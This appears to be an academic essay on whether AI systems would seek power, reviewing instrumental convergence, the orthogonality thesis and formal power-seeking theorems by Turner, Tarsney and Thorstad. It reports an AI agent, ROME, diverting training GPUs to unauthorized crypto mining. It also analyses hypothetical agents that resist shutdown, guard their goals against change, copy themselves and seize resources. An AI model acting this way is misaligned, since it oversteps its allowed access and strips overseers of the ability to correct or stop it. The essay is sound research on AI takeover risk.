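# Would AI systems want power? Instrumental convergence, power as an end in itself, and the argument from evolutionary fitness

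## What does it mean to want power as a means or as an end?

In the study of artificial intelligence (AI), power is the ability to influence outcomes, and power-seeking is behaviour that aims to gain or keep it. Philosophers and AI researchers disagree about whether capable AI systems would seek power. The question matters because a system with enough power could leave humans with little say over their own future. People who expect AI systems to seek power give two arguments.

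According to the convergence argument, staying in operation, holding resources and having room to act would help with almost any goal. Capable AI systems would therefore tend to pursue power whatever their designers built them to do, and might take it from humans.

According to the fitness argument, humans evolved a desire for power that no amount can satisfy, because reproductive success matters in evolution only relative to rivals. On this view, AI systems could acquire the same desire because humans build them and train them on human writing, and because they may come to compete with one another. A version of the argument appears in the forum post *The fundamental human value is power*.

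### An agent that took computing capacity

*Let It Flow* (2025) reports that ROME, an AI system that writes and runs code, diverted graphics processors from its training to cryptocurrency mining. No prompt included an instruction to mine, and the tasks did not require it. The Alibaba-backed team training ROME began investigating when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers, including some traffic that looked like mining. The engineers first suspected a misconfiguration or an intruder, but the violations recurred across training runs, and the firewall's timestamps matched episodes in the team's logs when ROME was calling tools and executing code.

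Suppose we know only that an AI system has taken more computing capacity than it was given. It may want the capacity as a means to another goal, much as a research group books extra machine time to finish a simulation. It may instead want capacity as an end, in which case it would keep collecting processors even with nothing to compute. Or it may have no goal behind the behaviour, and training may have happened to strengthen a habit of taking processors that recurs in circumstances similar enough to those of training.

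Mining did nothing for ROME's assigned tasks, so they do not obviously explain it, although mining yields money, which could serve some further goal. The team calls the episode "instrumental side effects" of tool use under training, which leaves unclear whether the mining was a means to a goal, because "instrumental" suggests a means while a side effect is something nobody aimed at. Semafor's *Chinese AI agent attempts unauthorized crypto mining* (2026) presents the case beside the warning that powerful AIs will have "convergent instrumental goals", which shows how readily people assume that such behavior is a means to something else. In describing the episode, the team names no goal that the mining served.

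An instrumental goal is something an agent wants because it helps to achieve something else. A terminal goal, often called a final or intrinsic goal, is something it wants for its own sake. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014), a commentary on a book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes final goals as those to which an agent tailors everything else it does. The same thing can be an instrumental goal for one agent and a terminal goal for another. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom 2012) uses survival as an example. Humans seem to value staying alive at least partly for its own sake. A designer could build a software agent that places no such value on survival, but if its goal lay in the future, it would still have a reason to keep running, because it could do more for the goal while it existed.

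One way to tell whether a system wants something as a means or as an end is to make the thing useless and see whether the system still pursues it. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, describe a system that learned, in a simulated world, to collect apples, avoid monsters and pick up shields, which helped against the monsters. When placed in a world without monsters, it kept picking up shields even though they were no longer useful. So the system was not treating shields as a means to be dropped once they stopped helping, but it is harder to say whether it valued them or merely had a habit of picking them up. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, describes a similar system that was trained to open chests with keys but began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He says that it had developed the goal of collecting keys, but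 the behaviour alone would also fit a habit.

Flexibility is better evidence of a goal. If the usual route to the keys is blocked and the system finds another, it is behaving as though it is after the keys. If it keeps running into the obstacle, habit looks more likely. *Robustness and Resource Control* (Levinstein and Rushing, 2023) uses William James's phrase for this, "fixed end, varying means", in its account of planning.

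### Agents, training and selection

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, roughly defines an artificial agent as one that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and behaves in whatever ways it believes will best achieve those goals. Saying that such a system "wants" something need not imply more than this. Bales and colleagues stress that the worry about AI systems gaining power does not depend on their being conscious or having humanlike desires.

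A language model produces text in response to text, so it is not much of an agent on its own. It becomes the core of an agent when a person gives it an objective in ordinary language, it drafts a plan, and other software carries out that plan and returns the results so the model can revise the plan.

In reinforcement learning, designers train a system to do a task without specifying how. They let the system attempt the task, score the attempt with a signal called reward, and modify the system so that it does better next time, over many rounds. Reward shapes the system, but the system does not necessarily end up wanting reward or what its designers had in mind.

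Natural selection is the process by which heritable traits become more common because their bearers leave more offspring than others do. A type's absolute fitness is the average number of surviving offspring its members leave. Its relative fitness is that number compared with the population average, and this determines whether the type becomes a larger share of the population. For example, a type that averages three offspring in a population that averages four can grow in number while its share of the population shrinks.

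### The orthogonality thesis

Bostrom argues that intelligence does not guarantee that a system will come to see grabbing power as pointless or wrong. His orthogonality thesis holds that almost any level of intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, and he sees no contradiction in a system that is very good at these and whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on an island. He allows some exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold complicated goals, and a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

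Bostrom argues that even if some moral facts would motivate any fully rational being, a system could be excellent at planning and still lack whatever further faculty it needs to grasp them. His thesis therefore doesn't depend on the claim that morality is a matter of taste. Stuart Armstrong, then his colleague at Oxford, defends a narrower version of the thesis in *General Purpose Intelligence*. Armstrong's first step is to show that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist.

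Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon accept that the thesis holds for planning skill, but deny that planning skill alone would make a system dangerous. According to Bales and colleagues, they think a system that threatened humanity would need a richer general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its own goals. A system that reflected would seek rational and ethical coherence, and so might abandon an arbitrary goal. Bales and colleagues reply that there are vivid historical examples of people who threatened large parts of humanity without examining themselves in this way. That is a good reply to the claim that dangerous ability must come with moral reflection, but it doesn't establish how often the two occur together.

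The AI researcher Ben Goertzel objects that the thesis may be true but irrelevant. He argues that human intentions, technical limits and training materials all constrain the goals that real systems acquire, so we can learn little about those goals from the full range of possible ones. This seems right, though the thesis, as a claim about what could exist, still rules out inferring that a system is safe because it is very intelligent. To predict what a particular system will pursue, we need evidence about how it acquired its goals.

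### What "power" can mean

Power, broadly defined, is the ability to influence which outcomes occur. Tarsney gives a similar but more exact definition, on which an agent has more power when it can bring about a wider range of probability distributions over outcomes. Money, energy and computing capacity count as power on this definition to the extent that they raise the agent's chance of success at whatever it attempts. Other writers often mean something narrower, and Levinstein and Rushing distinguish several senses that people often confuse.

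Most people first think of power as control over resources. The President of the United States can move money and goods and can direct other people, and Levinstein and Rushing count both abilities as resource control. They include only resources that matter to humanity, so owning one of Jupiter's moons would not count. Power over other people is worth distinguishing from control of other resources, because an agent can have one without the other. A machine might control an oil field although nobody obeys it, and a skilled confidence trickster can direct people while owning almost nothing.

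Power can also mean robustness, which means being in a position to reach your goal even if things go wrong. If two people are taking a bus to the airport and only one can pay for a taxi if the bus breaks down, that person has more power in this sense. What counts as power therefore depends on the goal. A chess player who controls the centre of the board also has this kind of power, even if she doesn't yet know how she will win.

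Finally, a position can be powerful in the sense that it is useful for many possible goals. An observer needs this sense of power to predict how an agent with unknown goals will behave. Survival ranks very high by this measure. Being president ranks lower than one might think, because the job interferes with goals such as playing professional baseball or avoiding reporters.

The meaning of "power" can shift from one of these senses to another within an argument. Levinstein and Rushing imagine a great mathematician who wants to spend her time proving theorems. She would cross the street for an extra ten million dollars, but she might well refuse to spend much of her life getting rich. Someone might argue that she wants to be well placed to go on proving theorems whatever happens, that being well placed in this way is power, and that she must therefore want what the president has, since the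 president has more power than anyone. But the presidency would leave her hardly any time for theorems. Each step of the argument sounds acceptable, yet "power" means robustness at the start and control over resources and people by the end.

The conclusion could still be true of some other agent. Levinstein and Rushing grant that taking control might be among an AI system's best options if it saw humans as a threat to its survival, or needed large amounts of a raw material that humans also need. But the conclusion then depends on facts about the system's goal and situation, which an argument has to supply.

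A very broad definition of power also has a problem. Gallow, a philosopher whom Tarsney quotes, observes that if power just means the ability to pursue your ends effectively and without costs, then it is a tautology that power is useful. Broadening the definition makes it easier to show that agents have reason to want power, but we then learn less from that result about whether humans would lose theirs.

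### Means, limits and other people

We can know whether an agent wants power as a means or as an end without knowing how much power it wants, or what it would do to others to get it.

In the convergence argument, an agent wants power as a means to other goals. In the fitness argument, people have a terminal appetite for power, meaning that they want it for its own sake. This appetite may have evolved because power led to more offspring, but a person who has it need not be thinking about offspring. According to the fitness argument, the appetite is also insatiable, so getting more power does not reduce it. But a terminal appetite need not be insatiable. Someone may want to chair the village council for its own sake, win the post, and be satisfied, with no pull towards any higher office.

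An agent that wants something only as a means can still want it without limit. For example, an agent might want to calculate as many digits of pi as possible. It would have no interest in computers for their own sake, but if each additional processor yielded as many new digits as the last, its demand for processors would never weaken.

Even a modest goal can lead an agent to keep acquiring resources forever. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants only to make 32 paperclips. Suppose it has made them and is 99 per cent sure that all 32 meet the specification. A round of checks and repairs raises this to 99.9 per cent, another to 99.99, and so on without ever reaching certainty. Each round is worth less than the one before, but if acquiring resources has no downside and the agent has nothing better to do, it has a reason to acquire them for one more round. If each round instead has a downside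 of 0.0005, on a scale where success is worth 1, the first two rounds are worth running because they gain 0.009 and 0.0009, but the third is not because it gains only 0.00009. The size of the downside then determines when the agent stops, even though its final goal never changes.

Whether an agent wants power as a means or as an end, and how much of it the agent wants, doesn't settle whether it would harm other people to get it. Thorstad is sure that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. A scholar who wants to learn without limit gains power in Tarsney's sense, since information tends to expand what an agent can do, but doesn't have to take anything from anyone. A parent who steals a single dose of medicine for a sick child wants a limited amount,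 only as a means, but takes it from someone else.

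## Why would power be useful to an agent with almost any goal?

According to the convergence argument, power would be useful to agents whose goals have almost nothing in common. Researchers first argued for this informally, with examples such as a chess-playing robot, and later tried to prove it.

### From a chess robot to power

In March 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro told a workshop in Memphis that even a robot whose only goal was to win chess games could do harm. He said that unless its designers took great care, it would try to stop people from unplugging it, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources. The transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), summarizes the argument of his paper *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro 2008).

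A chess-playing robot can't win any more games once someone switches it off, so by its own standard almost anything is better than being switched off. It would also win fewer games if it stopped caring about chess, so it has a reason to protect its goal from change. Space, time, matter and energy help with almost every goal, so it has a reason to gather them, and the goal of winning at chess gives it no reason to avoid hurting anyone in the process. Omohundro calls these tendencies "drives", meaning that they will be present unless someone deliberately counteracts them.

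This reasoning depends very little on chess, but it does assume that the system pursues its goal consistently. Omohundro argues that we should expect this too. Suppose an agent prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. It will keep paying for trips without ending up better off, and anyone who notices can profit from it. He argues that rivals exploit weaknesses like this, and that an AI system able to improve itself would remove even the weaknesses that nobody had exploited yet. It would end up as an expected-utility maximiser, an idealised agent that always chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted value by its own preferences.

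Bostrom doubts that this pressure towards coherence is so general. A clever bookmaker could bankrupt an agent whose beliefs broke the rules of probability, but an agent that expects to meet no such bookmaker, or that declines to bet, loses little by leaving its beliefs incoherent, and it saves the effort of fixing them. Tarsney is also sceptical, although he assumes expected-utility maximisation in his own proofs. The informal case can probably survive these doubts, because an agent doesn't need perfectly coherent preferences to work out that it can't pursue its goals after someone unplugs it.

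Bostrom turned the list of drives into a general thesis. He claims that some things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists survival, unchanged final goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources. Thorstad and Gallow both question whether the usefulness of power shows that agents would pursue it. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good reason to file a tax return, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. A later statement on Omohundro's site, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), keeps the word and compares these tendencies with human and animal drives. But it also describes them as instrumental subgoals, so the disagreement seems to be mostly about wording.

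Much of Bostrom's discussion concerns exceptions. An agent might deliberately change its final goals if others could inspect them, because a partner who can see that it values keeping promises for their own sake will offer it better deals. Software that can copy itself may have little reason to care whether any particular copy survives, as long as something with the same goal does. An agent with good advisers may not need much intelligence, and intelligence has costs. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after it attaches itself permanently to a rock.

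The usefulness of extra resources also depends on the agent's situation. Bostrom imagines a superintelligent agent without serious rivals, which could colonise much of the observable universe by building and launching one self-copying probe. Even if it cared only about events on its home planet, it could use distant matter to build computers to plan those events better and defences to protect them. But an agent for which space travel is difficult may gain too little from expansion to justify the effort, and an agent that starts late may find that others have already taken everything within reach. Bostrom acknowledges that we don't fully understand how powerful rivals would change these reasons for acquiring resources.

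Tarsney points out that the concept of power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's paper or Bostrom's. It is central to Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). In a passage that Tarsney quotes, Carlsmith says that power is extremely useful for accomplishing objectives, "almost by definition". Focusing on power simplifies the argument, because survival, resources and intelligence no longer need separate defences if each is a way of having power. Carlsmith is also more specific about which agents should worry us, namely systems that make plans, understand their strategic situation, and pursue objectives that their designers would regard as a problem. He thinks such systems will by default have incentives to gain and keep power.

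Carlsmith also considers the objection that humans seek power only because evolution favoured it, and that AI systems will not share this history. He replies that the simple form of this objection does not address the argument, which is based on the usefulness of power and not on human nature. He gives more weight to a stronger version, which is that training AI systems out of unintended power-seeking may not be very hard if people actively try, whereas human evolution involved no such effort.

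### Counting the goals that favour staying on

None of these writers says how many goals count as "a wide range", or how we could check. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) supplied a way to count them. It uses a standard model from reinforcement learning, the Markov decision process, which treats the world as a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action, which determines the next state or the odds of entering each state. A reward function represents the agent's goal by assigning a number to every state. The agent adds up the rewards of the states it passes through, but it may discount later ones, multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where γ (gamma) is between 0 and 1. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its full value if γ is 0.5, and about nine tenths if γ is 0.99.

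A policy is a rule for what the agent does in each state, and a policy is optimal if no other policy does better. The question is then which actions are optimal for most reward functions.

Suppose an agent stands in a corridor with two doors. One leads to shutdown, which it can never leave. The other leads to a room where it can choose to read, paint or play the piano forever. The agent is perfectly patient, so it cares only about where it ends up. We know nothing about its goal, so we draw a value for each of the four lasting states independently and uniformly from 0 to 1.

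Each of the four states is equally likely to have the highest value, so the best state is in the room with probability 3/4, and in those cases the optimal choice is to avoid shutdown. Shutdown is worth 1/2 on average. In the room the agent can pick the best of three values, which is 3/4 on average because the chance that all three fall below some number x is x³. The probability and the average are equal because the draws are uniform. If the best value in the room is 0.8, for example, the chance that shutdown is worth less than that is also 0.8. With another distribution the averages would change, but the room would still hold the best state with probability 3/4, provided that all four values came independently from the same continuous distribution.

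Whether an agent tends to avoid shutdown depends on how much it values the future. An agent with γ at zero cares only about the next state, so it compares shutdown with standing just inside the room. If the values of those two states also come from the same distribution, the agent is as likely to prefer shutdown as the room.

Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to achieve a range of goals from there. They write it in capitals, and for a state s the formula is

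POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the average of [V(s) − R(s)]

where R(s) is the reward for being in s now, V(s) is the total discounted reward that an optimal policy would earn starting from s, and the average runs over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The fraction in front keeps the total from growing without limit as the agent becomes more patient. In the example, the POWER of the room is 3/4 and that of shutdown is 1/2.

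These numbers depend on the probabilities we assign to different goals. If we were certain that the agent valued only shutdown, shutdown would have the greatest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore defined "most goals" without assuming which goals are likely, by taking a reward function and shuffling its rewards among the states.

The values 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 can be assigned to the four lasting states in 24 different orders. Shutdown gets the 0.9 in six of them, and a state in the room gets it in the other 18. This is because we can turn each order where shutdown has the top value into three where a state in the room has it, by swapping shutdown's value with that of reading, painting or the piano. The same reasoning works for any four different values. In the formal definition, a claim holds for "most" reward functions if, whichever one we start with, the claim is true for at least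 as many of its shuffled versions as it is false for.

The general theorem rests on the same idea. If one set of lasting outcomes contains a copy of another, meaning that swapping states around would turn the smaller set into part of the larger one, then a perfectly patient agent will tend to end up in the larger set. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so when an agent could settle in several other states instead, avoiding shutdown is optimal for most reward functions. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with a position in the video game Pac-Man where a ghost kills Pac-Man if he moves left, while other moves keep thousands of long-run patterns of play within reach. Staying alive is therefore optimal for most reward functions, including the many that look nothing like the game's own score.

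The theorem doesn't imply that an agent will avoid every state in which it could get stuck. For most goals, it would be a mistake for a robot to stop forever in the middle of a room, but the robot can pass through the middle and carry on, which it can't do after being shut down.

The theorem covers most reward functions, but it doesn't show that the same result holds for most of the AI systems people are likely to build. Suppose a designer wants the agent in the corridor to switch itself off, and assigns 1 to shutdown and 0 to everything else. That reward function has only four distinct versions, and three of them make the room the better choice. The agent will still shut down, because it has the version the designer chose. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that their count weights every version equally, although people may be likelier to specify some than others, and that designers usually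 try to specify a good reward function. They reply that it may be hard to find one that doesn't create bad incentives to seek power. That may be true, but it is a claim about how hard the engineering is, and the count doesn't establish it.

### Agents that are less than perfect

The theorem also covers only optimal policies in environments where the agent can see the full current state. Turner and colleagues note that learned policies are rarely optimal and that in most real tasks the agent can see only part of the state. They say their results do not prove that superintelligent systems would seek power.

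They also show that the idea of power becomes less clear for an agent with limited knowledge. We wouldn't normally say you have the power to win the lottery, even though some sequence of actions would have you buy the winning ticket. In one of their examples, an agent can reach five final states, but two of them lie behind single actions hidden among an astronomically large number of others. With values again drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, an agent that knows nothing and acts at random can expect a value of 1/2. It can expect 3/4 once it has learned to reach the three easy states, and 5/6 if it finds all five, so learning how the world works is itself a way for it to gain power. A perfect agent would have more power in the branch with the hidden states than in the other branch, but an agent that hasn't found those states has less usable power there.

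A later theorem doesn't require agents to be optimal. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli 2022) covers any decision procedure that we can redirect by changing a setting. For example, a rule might have a setting from 1 to 6 and choose A if the setting is 1 and B otherwise. The rule maximises nothing, but five of its six settings lead to B. The theorem doesn't apply to a rule that chooses A whatever the setting, because that rule isn't retargetable. When the setting can redirect a procedure from a small set of outcomes to a larger one, most settings produce something in the larger set, and staying alive usually keeps the larger set available to an agent. Turner and Tadepalli also drop the requirement that the agent can see everything.

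A remaining objection is that training, unlike shuffling, selects some goals over others. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) define a training-compatible goal set as all the goals consistent with the rewards an agent received in training, and they assume the agent has learned one of these. They prove, under some simplifying assumptions, that an agent in a new situation where it can either shut down or avoid shutting down is likely to avoid it. Training narrows the range of possible goals in their model, but not enough to remove this tendency. How far the result applies to real systems depends on whether training leaves the value of shutdown as undetermined as the model assumes. It may not, since developers can train on shutdown directly.

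### What would an agent with random goals choose?

Tarsney thought that these theorems assumed too much. They treat the agent's goal as a series of rewards collected step by step, and they make substantial assumptions about its surroundings. He instead uses decision trees, in which choices and chance events branch until they reach one of a finite number of final outcomes. The agent may rank those outcomes in any way. Each plan gives it a lottery, which is a set of probabilities for the final outcomes. He represents the agent's position at any point in the tree as the collection of lotteries it can still choose from.

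His random agent is an expected-utility maximiser whose goals we know nothing about. We have no reason to think it prefers any given outcome to another, and we can't exclude any pattern of preferences. We assume only that it isn't indifferent between all the outcomes, because then it would have no goal. If it values two options equally, it picks one at random.

Suppose such an agent has to choose between a position with more power and one with less. Tarsney distinguishes three strengths of convergence. Power is weakly convergent if the agent is at least as likely to choose the position with more power as the one with less. Power is strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the position with more power, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses that position with probability 1. In each case, the claim must hold for every way of generating random goals that fits the description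 above.

He then compares four ways of saying that one position confers more power than another.

| Relation | When the stronger position confers more power | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | It offers every lottery that the weaker position offers, and at least one more | Strict, not absolute |
| Interiority | It extends the weaker position's range of lotteries in every direction | Absolute |
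| Permuted inclusion | It meets the test for inclusion once we have swapped some outcomes around | Weak only |
| Permuted interiority | It meets the test for interiority once we have swapped some outcomes around | Strict, not absolute |

Suppose officials are about to draw lots to decide which of four towns, A, B, C and D, will get a new hospital. An agent without influence has to accept a 1/4 chance for each town. An agent with influence can either leave the draw alone or raise A's chance to 1/2, which leaves the others with 1/6 each. It has more power by inclusion because it has the same option as the first agent, plus another. An agent that thinks A is better than the average town will want the extra option. One that thinks A is worse than average has no use for it, and will toss a coin to choose between the two positions. So a random agent is more likely than not to choose the position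 with influence, but it isn't certain to.

If the agent can raise the chance of whichever town it likes to 1/2, it has more power by interiority. The result is absolute because every agent that isn't indifferent between the towns gains from being able to move probability towards its favourite.

These relations apply only when the stronger position offers everything that the weaker one does. Most choices aren't like that. For example, an agent might have to choose between influence over town A and the same influence over town B, and an observer who doesn't know the agent's goals has no reason to rank one above the other. Permuted inclusion and permuted interiority handle such cases by letting us swap the outcomes before we compare the positions.

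The results are weaker, however. Suppose that there are only three towns, and that the first position fixes the probabilities at 1/2 for A, 1/3 for B and 1/6 for C. The second position offers a choice between 1/3 for A and 1/2 for B, or 1/6 for A and 2/3 for B, with C at 1/6 in both. If we swap A and B, the first position's lottery becomes one of the two in the second, so the second position confers more power by permuted inclusion. But an agent that prefers A to B will choose the first position and an agent that prefers B to A will choose the second, and we have no reason to think one preference is more likely than the other. The second position's extra lottery doesn't change this, because it appeals only to agents that prefer B, which would have chosen that position anyway.

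Permuted interiority avoids this problem because it gives agents that are undecided between the two positions a reason to prefer the stronger one. Tarsney proves that permuted interiority is strictly convergent. It isn't absolutely convergent, because an agent may care mostly about a town that the weaker position favours.

### Why no single scale of power will do

Many pairs of positions don't stand in any of these relations. Tarsney proves that no measure can both give every position a score for power and let us predict that a random agent would tend towards the position with the higher score.

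In the earlier example of the four towns, the agent might have to choose between a veto and a boost. The veto rules out one town and gives each of the other three a 1/3 chance. The boost raises one town's chance to 1/2 and gives each of the other three a 1/6 chance.

An agent that is easy to please values three of the towns at 1 and the fourth at 0. If it uses the veto to remove the fourth town, it is sure of getting 1. If it boosts a town it likes, the fourth town still has a chance of 1/6, so the agent can expect only 5/6. It therefore chooses the veto. An agent that is hard to please values one town at 1 and the other three at 0. The veto gives its favourite a chance of 1/3 and the boost gives it 1/2, so this agent chooses the boost.

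Any complete ranking by power must place the veto at least as high as the boost, or the boost at least as high as the veto. In the first case, we can generate random goals, with no bias towards any particular town, so that nearly all agents are hard to please and choose the boost. In the second, we can make nearly all of them easy to please, and they will choose the veto. So the ranking fails even the test for weak convergence.

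Tarsney mentions one measure that looks reasonable. It takes the highest probability the agent could give to the hospital's ending up in each possible set of towns, and averages these figures. The veto scores lower than the boost for single towns (1/3 against 1/2), the same for pairs (2/3), and higher for sets of three (1 against 5/6). Over all sixteen sets, counting the empty set and the full one, the averages are exactly equal, at about 0.65. The veto and the boost therefore confer the same power by this measure, but we can't infer from this which of them a given population of agents would choose.

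Different kinds of agent want different kinds of power. Some mainly need protection against a few terrible outcomes, while others need a better chance of a few excellent ones. To tell which kind an agent is, we need to know something about how it got its goals, but the convergence thesis seemed to make that information unnecessary.

### When power is close to absolute

These differences matter less as power approaches its maximum. Tarsney defines absolute power as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent that could choose the town would get exactly what it wanted, whether it was easy or hard to please, so no expected-utility maximiser would prefer another position.

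Nobody is likely to have absolute power, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive, because slight changes in the probabilities open to an agent change its expected utility only slightly. Suppose that the agent can give any town it chooses a chance of 0.97, leaving 0.01 for each of the others. The agent that is hard to please then has an expected utility of 0.97, far more than the 1/2 it would get from the boost. The agent that is easy to please can expect 0.99, but it turns down near-absolute power because the veto already guarantees it something it likes. This fits Tarsney's qualification that most such agents will be tempted by near-absolute power unless their prospects without it are already very good or seeking it has very serious drawbacks.

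The convergence thesis is therefore most informative about an agent with a good chance of taking control of nearly everything, the case in which Bostrom thought the reasons for gathering resources were clearest. It is much less informative about an agent in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people are far from having absolute power, and seeking power is risky and tends to rule out a quiet private life.

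An agent can have even absolute power without taking power from anyone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who all want mushrooms and green peppers, but who are so meek that each would go along with any other suggestion. Each of them has absolute power over the toppings. Once people want different things and won't give way, one person can have the power to get an outcome only if the others lack the power to prevent it. Tarsney leaves open when this would make disempowering others useful, and Turner and colleagues say they do not yet understand this formally either.

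Tarsney also considers agents that are averse to seeking power as such. If an agent might have an aversion of any strength, we can't be certain that it will choose the position with more power, so absolute convergence fails. He suggests that the weaker forms might still hold, because someone who knows nothing about an agent's preferences has no more reason to expect an aversion to power than an attraction to it. That argument doesn't apply if developers have trained a system to avoid seeking power, because we then have a reason to expect the aversion. Tarsney doesn't claim that the goals of actual AI systems will be anything like random.

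### Is the thesis true by definition?

Gallow complains that if power just means the ability to pursue your ends, it is trivially useful. This complaint applies fairly directly to Carlsmith's remark that power is useful "almost by definition".

Tarsney replies that his relations are different, because they compare the lotteries open to an agent without reference to what the agent wants. He admits that his results for inclusion and interiority are elementary, but they still needed proof. The failure of permuted inclusion shows that a reasonable definition doesn't guarantee the result.

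Turner and colleagues give a similar example, in which an agent can move to a position whose POWER is 3/4 or to one whose POWER is 2/3. Every lasting outcome worth aiming for from the weaker position can also be reached from the stronger one, yet moving to the weaker position is optimal with probability 2/3. For most goals the stronger position is a detour, like going home through the central station, even though you can get to more places from there.

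Tarsney also argues that his results help predict what agents would give up for power. Suppose an agent in the hospital draw can leave every town's chance at 1/4, or can try to gain the boost at some risk that the attempt fails and the hospital goes to a town it values at 0. The agent that is hard to please can expect 1/4 if it does nothing and 1/2 if it gains the boost, so it will accept any risk below one in two. The agent that is easy to please can expect 3/4 if it does nothing and 5/6 with the boost, so it will accept only a risk below one in ten. When one position has more power than another by interiority, every agent with a goal will run some risk to reach the more powerful position, though how much risk depends on the goal. This prediction about behaviour doesn't follow from the meaning of the word "power".

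The results also support some of the more specific claims on Bostrom's list. Survival gives an agent at least as much power as destruction, and normally more, because a destroyed agent can only do nothing, and a surviving agent can usually choose to do nothing too. Free information can't reduce an agent's options, because the agent can always ignore it. Tarsney is more cautious about money, energy and computing capacity, because supposing that these help with every possible end takes a good deal of idealisation.

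He concedes that inclusion and interiority will rarely hold exactly, because most real choices close off some possibilities while opening others. For example, gathering information almost always takes time or other resources, and an agent that spends a week on it may find that the best use for the information has gone by the time it finishes.

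## Does it follow that AI systems would pursue power?

Power could be useful to almost every agent even if few agents pursued it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims that people often run together. The weakest is that power would raise an agent's chances of success for a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue power. The strongest is that they would pursue it so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently and catastrophically lose control of its future. Warnings of catastrophe depend on this third claim. Bostrom moves from the first claim to the second in a single sentence, joining them with the word "implying".

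Thorstad uses his own refusal to rob a bank to explain why an agent may not pursue something that would be useful to it. If he considered only some of his goals, he might favour the robbery, but his decision depends on everything he cares about. He does pursue money in moderation, for example by earning a salary. Few people rob banks, and hardly anyone seeks control over all of humanity, partly because most of us find the prospect unappealing.

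An agent without scruples might also decline to pursue power. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow says that a billion dollars might help him pursue his ends, but he is unlikely to try to get it, because he values the time it would take more than the wealth, and he might fail anyway. Some people reply that the downsides would be small for a superintelligent system. Gallow answers that a downside is something an agent doesn't want, so anyone who says the downsides would be small is making an assumption about the agent's desires, which the orthogonality thesis was supposed to discourage. I think this answer is only partly right. A system that could earn a billion dollars in an afternoon would give up less time than Gallow would, whatever else it wanted to do with the time. But greater ability doesn't make an agent object any less to what it would have to do.

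Wanting power also doesn't imply wanting enough of it to destroy anyone. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne discuss a state that seeks power but doesn't destroy all its competitors, because it values the welfare of people in other states at least modestly. They are sympathetic to the general point, and think it is unsettled exactly how strong convergence arguments are.

### Avoiding shutdown is not taking over

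Turner and colleagues proved that most shuffled versions of an agent's rewards favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad objects that this theorem gives no reason to think an AI system would try to take over in the first place. It does give a reason to expect that a system already trying to take over would resist being switched off.

Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents who care enough about the future will tend to gather resources at the expense of other agents. Thorstad considers two ways to derive this from what they did prove. First, an agent that wants to keep its options open might need resources, and might need to stop humans from using theirs to close those options. But Gallow points out that getting rid of humans also closes some options, because it leaves fewer agents to interact with. Second, the conjecture might follow from the definition of power as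 the ability to achieve a range of goals. An agent that wants to save the whales has a reason to seek power in that sense, but so does one that wants to benefit humanity. Whether humans lose anything depends on what the agent would do with its power, which the theorem does not cover.

*What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes an older model, by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, that deals with resources directly. The model divides the universe into regions, and its agent maximises the sum of the values it places on what happens in each. The agent can move resources between regions, and it will drain a region it is indifferent to if the resources would achieve more elsewhere. Suppose that moving resources out of the region where humans live would add 1 to the total. An agent that places no value on what happens to the humans will take the resources, but one that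 values leaving the humans alone at 2 won't. The model does describe an agent harming humans, but only because we have assumed that the agent doesn't care about them.

### Dreamland

Thorstad also asks whether designers could easily remove the tendency to avoid shutdown. He imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large region that the agent can move around in freely but never leave. Every state in Dreamland is a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

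The agent in the corridor was choosing between shutdown and a room where it can read, paint or play the piano. Suppose we replace shutdown with a Dreamland of nine states, in each of which the agent counts a different breed of sheep. There are now twelve lasting states, and we again draw a value for each independently from the same distribution. The best state is in Dreamland with probability 9/12, or 3/4, so a patient agent will probably go there. Before the change, it had the same probability of choosing the room. With 27 breeds of sheep, the probability of Dreamland rises to 9/10.

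If defenders of the theorem accept this result, designers seem to have an easy remedy, which is to tell their agents about Dreamland. Defenders could instead say that an intelligent agent would see through the trick, because counting merinos is so much like counting Suffolks that the agent would value them about equally. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this reply, but notes that it abandons the kind of argument that made shutdown look unattractive. If all nine kinds of counting have to share one value, we draw only four values, and the chance that Dreamland has the best state falls back to 1/4. But then someone could say that reading, painting and playing the piano should also share a value because they are all indoor hobbies, which would raise the chance to 1/2. We can't know which outcomes to count separately until we know which differences the agent cares about.

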